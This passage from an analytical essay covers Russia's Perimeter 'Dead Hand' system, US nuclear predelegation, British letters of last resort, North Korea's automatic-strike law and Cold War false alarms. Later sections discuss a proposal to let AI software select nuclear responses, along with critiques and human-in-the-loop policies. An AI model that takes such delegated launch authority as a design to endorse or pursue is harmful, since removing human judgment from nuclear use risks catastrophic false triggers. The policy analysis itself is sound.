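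In June 1993 Hines asked another general, Iurii Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich would know more about nuclear doctrine. Kirshin chose Danilevich, who had spent over 15 years as special assistant to the head of the General Staff's main planning directorate. He said Korobushin knew the technology very well, but the missile forces did not see the most sensitive plans. But Hines had asked about matters such as first strikes and limited strikes. Whether a trigger existed is largely an engineering question, and Korobushin, who was in charge of control systems, ought to have known the answer.

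Perhaps the equipment existed but the General Staff did not intend to use it. That would only partly reconcile the two generals' accounts, since Danilevich said that development had stopped. Hines also wrote up the Korobushin interview from notes, and the record shifts between a system that Russia has "right now" and one that "would have been" triggered, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

Blair's account made the system famous. According to the Russian business outlet RBC, the New York Times reported in 1993 that the system would automatically launch thousands of warheads if an attack killed the Soviet leadership. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, writes that Blair's source was Yarynich, who later clarified that people in a protected command post still made the final decision. The two accounts are therefore not independent, and where they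 differ Yarynich's is more reliable because he had worked on the system. Podvig made a related point in 2006, in reply to a reader of his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He wrote that Blair had confused the ability to launch missiles without their crews with an automatic decision to retaliate, although the two had little or nothing to do with each other.

In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the best-known book on the subject, the American journalist David Hoffman agrees with Yarynich that the planners considered full automation but kept duty officers in the bunker. Hoffman drew on Yarynich and on Kataev's papers, so his book does not independently confirm this. A speaker quoted in Daily Kos' *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009) calls the officers a "human firewall". That may be too generous, because little is known about how free they were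 to refuse.

### The proposal of 1985

In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote an internal paper on how to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which he thought extremely important, had not received adequate attention. Under the proposal, the top command would activate the system in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". Podvig posted a copy of the paper on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces in 2006.

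Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that a proposal was being neglected if the Soviet Union had already adopted it. His paper is therefore good evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic in 1985, the year it is usually said to have entered service. The paper doesn't show whether that changed later, and it gives only the view of an official who wanted a fully automatic system. Danilevich's testimony suggests why others did not want one.

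The paper is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's statement seven years later. Engineers may have added the automatic trigger in between, or Korobushin may have described something the equipment could do but nobody had approved. Kataev was in a good position to know, because he had apparently worked in Belyakov's department. He took part in the Korobushin interview, held in his office, and Hines recorded no objection from him.

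Kataev said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, a "pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty every night. If officials used the word "crisis" that broadly, a rule that Perimeter be activated only in a crisis might have allowed it to stay on for years. Perimeter was still being tested for most of that time, however, so Kataev's account is not evidence that anyone left it on.

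Podvig has changed how he describes the automatic option. In 2006 he wrote that the Soviet Union "never built this automatic Doomsday Machine", and told a reader that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2025 he wrote that the idea had lacked support among the leaders and that the command system had never operated in this mode. By September 2026 he was saying that the Soviet Union had not used the automatic mode at the time of the document, but that the capability had existed in the 1980s. He explained that once the leaders had sent the preliminary command, the system could in principle need only confirmation of an attack.

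If the automatic mode existed but was switched off, Soviet leaders could have turned it on in a crisis, but if it was never built, they could have relied only on the officers in the reserve post. Belyakov wrote of a proposal to *create* such a system, which fits Podvig's earlier wording better, while Podvig's later wording is closer to Korobushin. Podvig cites no new Soviet document for the change. He may now care less about whether an officer or a circuit triggers the launch.

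He is more worried about automation earlier in the process, when people assess the early-warning data and leaders decide whether to send the preliminary command. An official who approves whatever the computer reports adds no judgment there either. But most Soviet missile divisions ignored a mistaken preliminary command, which a circuit could not have recognized as a mistake.

### What reporters found in 2026

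On 26 September 2026 Danwatch published its investigation of Object 1335, the bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, with the Sunday Times and the Dossier Center. Its reporters had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database during 2024. The Russian authorities kept trying to restrict access, and the reporters got around the restrictions with computer scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

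Purchases for the bunker peaked in 2020 and 2021, according to The Insider. In 2020, contractors used 361.4 kilometres of cable, 5,429 light fixtures, 30 transformers and 160 ventilation units. A Danish engineering professor, Per Goltermann, estimated that the concrete was enough for at least 150,000 square metres of surface. This is strong evidence of a very large building project, but it is impossible to tell from invoices for cable and concrete whether an officer still has to approve a launch.

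Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, a Romanian report on the Danwatch article, gives more of the case for a revival. Experts and senior Russian military sources told the reporters that the work was meant to install a modern, highly automated version of Perimeter that could bypass the normal chain of command. Perimeter could already do that in the 1980s. The claim about automation depends mainly on what Khalin has written.

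Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty, and in 2026 that the site was technically able to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. He has also written in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper, that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. According to Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled Russian businessman, a person keeps the final decision in automated mode, while in automatic mode the leaders first have to switch the system on, and it can then retaliate without another human decision once the programmed conditions are met. Khodorkovsky founded the Dossier Center, so he has an interest in the story.

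Few people could know more about the upgrade than Khalin, but he was also describing his own achievement to fellow veterans. His account is good evidence that the equipment has an automatic mode, but not that anyone has activated it. He doesn't say which mode Russia normally uses or who would choose between them.

Podvig objected to the claim that Russia had "reactivated" the Dead Hand, because nobody had ever switched it off. The history poster from the unit at Kosvinsky Kamen records continuing work there, and he sees nothing in the upgrade that changes how Russia commands its nuclear forces. His argument for continuity is persuasive. He also disputes that the project shows paranoia in Moscow, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. He and Khalin both say the automatic capability exists, so they agree on this more than the headlines suggested.

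On 27 September the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that an autonomous control system based on artificial intelligence decides when to launch the command missiles. It also said that leaders can activate Perimeter after a warning of attack, and that it will then act unless someone turns it off within a set time. The Insider, citing Podvig's book, reports that Soviet planners considered a very similar design but abandoned it because they might not have been able to stop the system. Rossiyskaya Gazeta also quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", probably a garbled version of Valery Yarynich's name. The article is poor evidence of how Perimeter works, but it suggests that the government is content for people to believe the system is automatic.

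### The cost of keeping it secret

In Kubrick's film, Dr. Strangelove complains that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. The payoffs from the nuclear game can be used to calculate the harm done by keeping such a machine secret. Suppose an attacker believes a decapitating strike would leave only a 5 percent chance of retaliation, when Perimeter has raised the chance to 28 percent.

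| | What the attacker believes | Does it attack? | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Perimeter | 5% | Yes | −24 |
| Perimeter, kept secret | 5% | Yes | −42.4 |
| Perimeter, known and believed | 28% | No | 0 |

The attacker expects to gain 4.5 by striking, so it strikes, although its true expected payoff is −20.8. The defender would have been better off without the system, because in this game it loses more by retaliating than by yielding. A government that wanted revenge for its own sake would prefer retaliating to yielding, but it would still prefer not to be attacked.

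The Soviet government may have feared that publicity would help the United States find and attack the command missiles and antennas. But Soviet officials could have announced the rule for retaliation without revealing their locations, and Belyakov's proposal to notify the adversary shows that at least one official saw the value of an announcement.

Americans might not have believed the Soviet Union if it had announced Perimeter. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States that its procedures relied on delayed retaliation, and he doubts that an explanation would have worked. The Soviet government's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first met considerable scepticism. The United States saw the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first.

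The officers who built the system may also not have thought of it as a deterrent. Hines asked Korobushin whether strategists had ever used the term "deterrence". Korobushin answered that the leadership might have had such a concept, but that the military based its calculations on a retaliatory strike. An officer who saw Perimeter as an emergency radio link would have kept it secret as a matter of routine.

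That does not excuse the Soviet political leaders. According to Burr and Savranskaya, they had accepted by the late 1960s that nuclear forces should stop American leaders from thinking they could attack without terrible consequences. The Soviet leaders should therefore have seen why it mattered what Washington knew.

The speaker quoted by Daily Kos calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake and says Americans did not know about the system until after the Soviet Union collapsed. RBC, again following the New York Times, says American intelligence learned of it from the test of November 1984. Even if that is true, seeing two missiles fly would have revealed little about the conditions under which a reserve post could order a war, and an American president would have needed to know those conditions to be deterred by them.

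Russian officials and state media now mention the system openly. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, warned President Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* reports that the two men had been arguing over Trump's demand for an earlier deadline to end the war in Ukraine, and that Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to deploy. In September 2026 the military commentator Mikhail Khodarenok told the state broadcaster Vesti that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralysing the Russian leadership, because Perimeter would launch the nuclear forces.

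Khodarenok's version is a proper deterrent threat because it names the attack and the response, whereas Medvedev named no condition. Medvedev's remark was a taunt in a quarrel about Ukraine, and Trump answered it with a show of force. A threat to retaliate after a decapitating strike can have little effect in such a quarrel, because nobody was proposing such a strike.

### Whether it let Soviet leaders wait

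Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another Russian who has described the system, claimed that Perimeter was useful even if kept secret, because it reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch quickly. A leader who expected to lose the ability to retaliate might feel forced to fire as soon as a warning arrived. If he knew that the order to retaliate would go out even after his death, he could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

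A simple calculation can test the argument. Let *q* be the leader's confidence that the warning is true, and *r* the chance that retaliation will still be possible if he waits. Failing to retaliate after a real attack counts as a loss of 1, and starting a war by mistake counts as a loss of 10.

If he fires at once, he loses 10 if the warning is false, so his expected loss is 10(1 − *q*). If he waits, he loses 1 if the attack is real and retaliation does not survive it, so his expected loss is *q*(1 − *r*). Firing at once is better only if

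*q* > 10/(11 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.3, he should fire only if he is at least 93 percent sure. If *r* is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 99 percent, and the acceptable chance of error falls from about one in 15 to one in 100. A leader who is 96 percent sure should fire in the first case and wait in the second, while one who is 80 percent sure should wait in both.

The thresholds depend on how much worse a mistaken war would be than a failure to retaliate.

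| A mistaken war is | Confidence needed if *r* = 0.3 | Confidence needed if *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 59% | 91% |
| Ten times as bad | 93% | 99% |
| A hundred times as bad | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Perimeter would matter most to a leader who hated the thought of going unavenged almost as much as he feared starting a war by mistake. A more cautious leader would already need to be nearly certain of an attack before firing on a warning, so a better command system would make little difference to him. A leader with the payoffs of the nuclear game, who would rather yield than retaliate, would have no reason to fire on a warning at all.

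The calculation doesn't require a machine, since deeper bunkers, spare radio links or more mobile launchers would also raise *r*. But *r* also depends on the officers in the reserve post. Suppose the equipment would work 90 percent of the time and the officers would agree to launch only half the time. Then *r* drops to 0.45 and the threshold falls from 99 to about 95 percent. A leader who doubted his officers would have more reason to fire early, or to want the fully automatic system that Belyakov was promoting. No one has shown that Belyakov made this argument.

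### What the evidence says about waiting

Soviet experts worried that retaliation might be impossible after a delay. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had served on the defence ministry's military-technical committee, said in April 1993 that after an all-out strike the Soviet Union could have launched only 2 percent of its missiles. Two research institutes whose data he used had put the figure at 6 and 10 percent. Because the command system was the weak point, Kalashnikov thought only two of every 100 surviving silos would be able to launch. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have launched 13 of the 650 silo missiles that American intelligence expected to survive.

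Kalashnikov gave no date for the calculation, and he was arguing for better communications, so he had a reason to be pessimistic. He also reported to the General Staff that the United States had eight absolutely protected command centres and the Soviet Union none, and he proposed building two inside mountains. Leaders who believed him had good reason to want a system like Perimeter, and would have been tempted to fire early until they had one.

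Podvig supports part of the waiting argument. He writes that Soviet procedures let the leaders wait to confirm an attack before deciding to retaliate, and that the forces were not under pressure to "use them or lose them". But he explains this mainly by the Soviet aim of destroying a relatively small set of targets, which a few surviving missiles could do. Planners had also chosen in the early 1970s to wait out an attack, before work on Perimeter began. Even earlier, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, had forbidden officials to discuss launch on warning, according to witnesses cited by Burr and Savranskaya. Perimeter may have made the policy of waiting safer to keep, but it did not create it.

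Hines also recorded contrary testimony from Korobushin, who said his main objective had been a control system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy missiles. He believed he had achieved it. Satellites would see an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. The leaders could take more than 10 minutes to decide, because their order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Korobushin insisted that the Soviet Union was preparing only for this kind of strike, and asked why else it would have spent billions of rubles on the system.

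If Korobushin was right, the missile forces kept a plan to fire before the first warhead landed even though they had the Dead Hand. Podvig and Yarynich say instead that the launch order had to wait for explosions. Korobushin knew what the equipment could do in 14 minutes, but that does not prove that the leaders meant to use it that way. Still, a system that could deliver an order in 13 seconds allowed them to fire on a warning.

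The best evidence that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders would be testimony from a general secretary, defence minister or chief of the General Staff who faced an alarm and held back because he trusted the system. No such testimony is publicly known. Yarynich knew how Perimeter worked, but he was a colonel and would not have been on the leaders' conference call during an alarm. The false alarm of September 1983 is not evidence either, because Perimeter had not yet gone on duty.

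## Delegated authority, sealed orders and announced automatic strikes

When Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, American commanders had held emergency authority to use nuclear weapons for about fifteen years. President Eisenhower had given them this authority in advance, a practice called predelegation. Britain sends its submarine commanders to sea with sealed letters, and North Korea has announced by law that it will strike automatically. The arrangements all deal with a leader who may be dead or out of reach, but they leave survivors very different amounts of freedom.

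### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for the air defence of American territory, and signed a broader authorization in May 1957. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions, which he approved in late 1959. The instructions, since declassified and published by the National Security Archive (Burr 2001), covered a nuclear attack on the United States, missiles launched at it from a submarine, and major attacks on large American forces abroad. A commander's authority ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor.

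What a commander could do alone depended on the attack, according to another set of documents published by the National Security Archive.

| Situation | What a commander could order without the president |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threaten the United States from the upper atmosphere or the high seas | Nuclear weapons against them, without consulting anyone |
| Soviet forces attack American forces abroad | Nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory |
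| Soviet strategic forces attack the United States | An attack on Soviet territory, ordered by the head of the Strategic Air Command |

In the last two cases the commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as this was "consistent with the preservation of his command". This left him to judge whether he would lose his forces by waiting.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of the Strategic Air Command could act on his own authority only if he confirmed, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and could not reach the Joint Chiefs. The parallel *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which is not possible with a ballistic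 missile.

The rules were looser for attacks abroad. Burr points out that they mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Warsaw Pact troops had overwhelmed the Americans in West Germany with tanks.

Eisenhower tried to limit the authority to a few commanders. At a meeting in June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. He also opposed letting them delegate the authority further without his approval. This restriction seems to have failed in the Pacific. Communications between Washington and Admiral Harry Felt's headquarters in Hawaii regularly broke down for part of the day, and Felt gave similar authority to the officers below him, whose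 links to Hawaii were also unreliable.

A rough calculation supports Eisenhower's short list. If each commander has an independent 30 percent chance of surviving an attack with forces he can still direct, the chance that at least one survives is 30 percent with one commander, 92 percent with seven and 99 percent with fourteen. Going from seven to fourteen adds only seven points to the chance of survival, but it doubles the risk of mistaken nuclear use if each commander brings the same small risk. In the nuclear game, a 9 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker. Two commanders provide a 13 percent chance, even if the attacker sees only a 25 percent chance that survivors would fire. Real commanders' chances would not be independent, since one attack on the communications network could cut off several of them, so a few more than two would be prudent.

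### Why Washington kept it secret

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted the instructions kept secret because he expected them to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict the use of American nuclear weapons or even try to expel American forces. On the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, Eisenhower and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations, as Burr (2020) recounts in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*.

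Predelegation came up in the 1964 election campaign after the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke about it publicly. President Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved predelegation instructions in March. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

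In the early 1980s, historians found traces of presidents delegating nuclear release authority in advance, but proof came only with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Los Angeles Times reported in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, citing sources, that some elements of predelegation still existed in 1998.

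As a deterrent, predelegation had the same defect as Perimeter, which was that it was kept secret. A Soviet leader who thought that killing the president would paralyse the American forces had been told nothing official to the contrary, though he may well have guessed. According to the National Security Archive, another purpose was to keep a clash in Europe from automatically becoming an all-out war. Secrecy did less harm to that purpose, because limits on what a commander may do can restrain him whether or not the enemy knows about them.

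### Aircraft and rockets that carry the order

Delegated authority works only if the general who holds it can reach the weapons. From February 1961 until July 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept an aircraft in the air around the clock with a general on board, ready to take over if an attack destroyed the headquarters in Nebraska. The operation was code-named Looking Glass because the aircraft duplicated the work of the command post on the ground. From 1967, its crew could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground launch crews could not.

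The Emergency Rocket Communications System was the American counterpart of Perimeter's command missiles. From 1967 to 1991 the United States kept a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight they would have broadcast a launch message to bombers, submarines and missile crews.

The American rocket sent its message to people, who had to check it and carry it out, whereas the Soviet command missile could launch silo missiles without any action by their crews. A general aboard the Looking Glass aircraft needed an order from the president or a successor, or authority delegated to him earlier. These systems made retaliation possible after a decapitating strike, but did nothing to make an unwilling president retaliate.

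### The British letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the British government. He reportedly makes a series of checks first, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

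Nobody has published a letter, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Accounts of the system usually give four possible instructions:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- use your own judgment
- place the submarine under the command of an ally, such as the United States or Australia, if that is still possible

The prime minister therefore decides years before any attack, without knowing who will launch it, how much of Britain will survive or whether the attacker will have any weapons left. David Lewis thought that a surviving president could weigh these facts and would often find a reason for restraint. A prime minister who leaves a firm instruction gives up that chance, and one who tells the commander to use his own judgment passes it to an officer with very little information. But a hidden submarine can wait for days, so the officer does not face the time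 pressure of a silo commander with warheads minutes away.

Because the sealed orders are secret, a prime minister can bluff. Gregory Kavka thought governments might struggle to hide a bluff because many people take part in their decisions, but only the prime minister has to know what is in these orders. A prime minister who thinks revenge is pointless slaughter can say in public that Britain would retaliate, write orders not to, and never have to decide again.

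The attacker knows that the letters exist, but it did not know about Eisenhower's instructions. If it considers the four instructions equally likely, and sees an even chance that a commander left to decide for himself, or an ally, would fire, then the chance of retaliation is 50 percent. That falls to 45 percent if the submarine has a 90 percent chance of surviving and firing successfully. Even if the attacker thought that only one prime minister in eight would leave an instruction leading to retaliation, the chance would be about 11 percent after allowing for the submarine's reliability. An attacker convinced that no prime minister would order revenge would not be deterred, but few governments would risk their own destruction on that guess.

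### North Korea's announced strike

North Korea published its rule for automatic nuclear strikes in a law its parliament passed on 8 September 2022. The state news agency released the text as KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). If the command and control system over the nuclear forces is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan drawn up beforehand. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this clause as a warning that killing the leader, Kim Jong Un, would not neutralize his weapons. South Korean and American forces had used joint exercises to rehearse a strike to kill him.

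The law does not mention a machine. "Automatically" could refer to equipment or to a standing order to officers. Danger to the command system is enough to trigger a strike, and a conventional air raid might create that danger. Unlike the Soviet procedure, the clause does not require a nuclear explosion on the country's soil or a loss of contact with the leader.

A trigger that broad may weaken the threat. Roger Myerson pointed out that an enemy deciding whether to attack compares the punishment it expects if it does with the punishment it expects if it doesn't. In a conventional war, the United States might see a 50 percent chance that North Korea will fire even if American forces spare its leadership, because the fighting itself endangers the command links. If attacking the leadership raises the chance only to 54 percent, then with the payoffs of the nuclear game, the attack is slightly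 better than restraint, at −49.4 against −50. The trigger could still discourage the United States from starting the war.

APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, which covers the laws of 2013 and 2022, concludes that the automatic clause in the 2022 law would greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. The law also created a command organization to assist Kim, but APLN expects its role to be nominal because Kim still holds sole command. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes a balancing act between deterrence and a highly personalized system of government. To ensure retaliation after his death, a dictator has to give his generals a power he may not want them to have while he is alive.

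### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 news outlets around the world reported that North Korea had amended its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if a foreign attack killed or disabled Kim. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) is typical. However, the sentence these reports quoted comes from the nuclear policy law and matches that law's 2022 wording.

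In March, North Korea's parliament added a rule about delegation to the constitution. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* prints the old and new articles side by side. The 2023 version made the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim's main state office, commander of all the armed forces. The new Article 89 adds that he commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces". 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) stresses the word "may", because it leaves Kim the option of delegating. Despite its headline, the text of Bulin's *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* places delegation in the constitution and the automatic strike in the law. North Korea published the full constitution in November 2026, and Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text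 of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*, found that it confirmed the changes reported earlier.

Many commentators linked the amendment to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an attack on 28 February 2026. The historian Andrei Lankov called Iran "the wake-up call" in the Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*. The killing may explain the delegation clause, which parliament adopted about three weeks later, but it cannot explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old. Other parts of the revision follow a policy toward South Korea that Kim had announced in 2023. Lankov expects North Korean officers to carry out an order to retaliate, since they see any foreign strike as a threat to their existence.

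North Korea has announced an automatic strike, and its constitution allows its leader to let others decide. If officers hold that authority, the strike is automatic only in the sense that they are supposed to obey. It is not publicly known whether Kim has delegated any authority.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed that the United States go further than predelegation, arguing that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles took about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. In that time the warning system has to detect the attack, and the president has to understand it, choose a response and get an order out.

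Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An artificial intelligence system would then detect an attack, decide which approved response fitted it and direct the forces. They said this would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because the system would assess the incoming threat itself.

Lowther and McGiffin set out three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways, but would then have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin did not claim that artificial intelligence was clearly better. They admitted that it might ease the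 time pressure only "to a small degree", and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as a program learns the board game Go. They returned to the subject in March 2024 with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed the threat itself. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over long distances, so it gives the president more time, although its point of impact is harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can't reach the Strategic Command's base in Nebraska and would have trouble getting close to Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger, but they have been for decades.

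O'Brien then argued that the system would fail even if the threat were new. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false data to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will destroy many of them. A Go program, by contrast, always has complete and correct information about the board. O'Brien doubted that a system cautious enough to ignore missing or strange data would be any better than the people it replaced. He did want computers to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear warhead depot and unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over.

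O'Brien suggested cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and British-style letters on American submarines. These protect the ability to order retaliation, which is the actual weakness, since submarines at sea do not need to fire within six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin are right that waiting means absorbing the first blow, but a faster launch would not stop the warheads already on their way, so it would save few of the lives they were worried about.

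Their design also gives up much of what makes an automatic commitment believable. Kahn's machine would do one thing when a stated condition occurred, and an enemy could predict it. A system that chooses among responses is closer to Schelling's agent with its own motives, except that nobody has seen how it behaves in a war. An attacker might hope to disguise a large attack so that the system selected a small response.

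### Rules that keep a person in the decision

American policy, by contrast, has favoured human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress stated in the annual defence act for 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

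These texts cover different stages. The posture review includes the information the president acts on, the Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision, and the passage from the defence act concerns what follows the decision. A computer that assessed radar data and reported to the president that 200 missiles were coming would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, even if nobody had checked the data. All three are also declarations of policy, which a later government could abandon more easily than it could dismantle a machine.

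Podvig's doubt about an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on applies to presidents too. The United States already automates the assessment of early-warning data, so a president with six minutes and one computer-generated report may be in much the same position as that officer. Requiring a human decision therefore gives little protection unless the person has time, independent information and permission to refuse. A British submarine commander told to use his own judgment has time and permission, but little information.

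### From full discretion to none

The table starts with the arrangement that leaves the most freedom at the moment of launch. The British letters could go in several places, because one instruction gives the commander complete freedom and another orders him to fire.

| Arrangement | Who decides, and when | On what information | Is the adversary told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order, relayed by Looking Glass or rocket if necessary | The president or a successor, during or after the attack | Warning data and advice | Yes, in outline |
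| American predelegation | A senior commander, after an attack, if he cannot consult the president in time | Reports of the attack, which he has to confirm for a strike on Soviet territory | No |
| British letters of last resort | The prime minister, on taking office, sometimes leaving the choice to the commander | The prime minister knows nothing of the attack; the commander knows that Britain has gone silent | It knows that the letters exist but not what they contain |
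| Perimeter with officers in the reserve post | The leaders authorize retaliation in advance; the officers send the order | Explosions and lost contact | No, in Soviet times |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim, through a plan made in advance; whether officers can refuse is unknown | Danger to the command system | Yes |
| Lowther and McGiffin's proposal | The president approves the options in advance; software chooses among them | Sensor data, as the software interprets them | Not specified, though deterrence would require it |
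| Kahn's Doomsday Machine | The builders, when they switch it on | Five nuclear explosions | Yes |

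## False alarms and the price of removing human judgment

If nobody is free to refuse a launch, nobody can stop one that is based on a mistake. Soviet, Russian and American warning systems produced several serious false alarms between the mid-1970s and 1995, and each time people stopped the response well short of a launch. A machine in their place might have carried out its automatic commitment even though the event it was meant for had not happened, an error called a false trigger.

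### Soviet mistakes in the 1970s

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically sent a mistaken order to about thirty Soviet command centres, and all but one missile division ignored it. The order was for units to go on combat alert, as they would in a crisis. Yarynich called it a preliminary command, but Podvig explains that it was not one in the usual sense and did not make a later launch order possible. Even the division that obeyed was therefore a long way from firing.

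On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. The unit's commander demonstrated the system by running the combat computer in training mode, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the radar site sent an alarm to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system wrongly identified the trajectory of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to begin the retaliation procedure.

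### Test data on live screens

The United States had a similar accident on 9 November 1979. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, it began shortly before 9 a.m., when computers at NORAD headquarters showed a massive Soviet strike. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning. The warning also appeared at the Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

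Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews ran to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. After six minutes, satellites had still detected no missiles, and the alarm ended. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start.

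The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack and had somehow moved from a test onto the live displays. Four command centres agreed that an attack was under way because they were all looking at the same false data. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

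Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts that during one of these alarms a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning and reported that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call the aide raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. Writers often connect it with the November 1979 alarm, but that one began later in the morning, so the June date fits much better.

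### A 46-cent chip

NORAD's computers continually sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May 1980 the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and 9,000 appeared at the Pentagon's alternate command centre, but nobody acted. The fault returned early on 3 June and lasted much longer. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from official accounts that disagree on some details.

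| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | The Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
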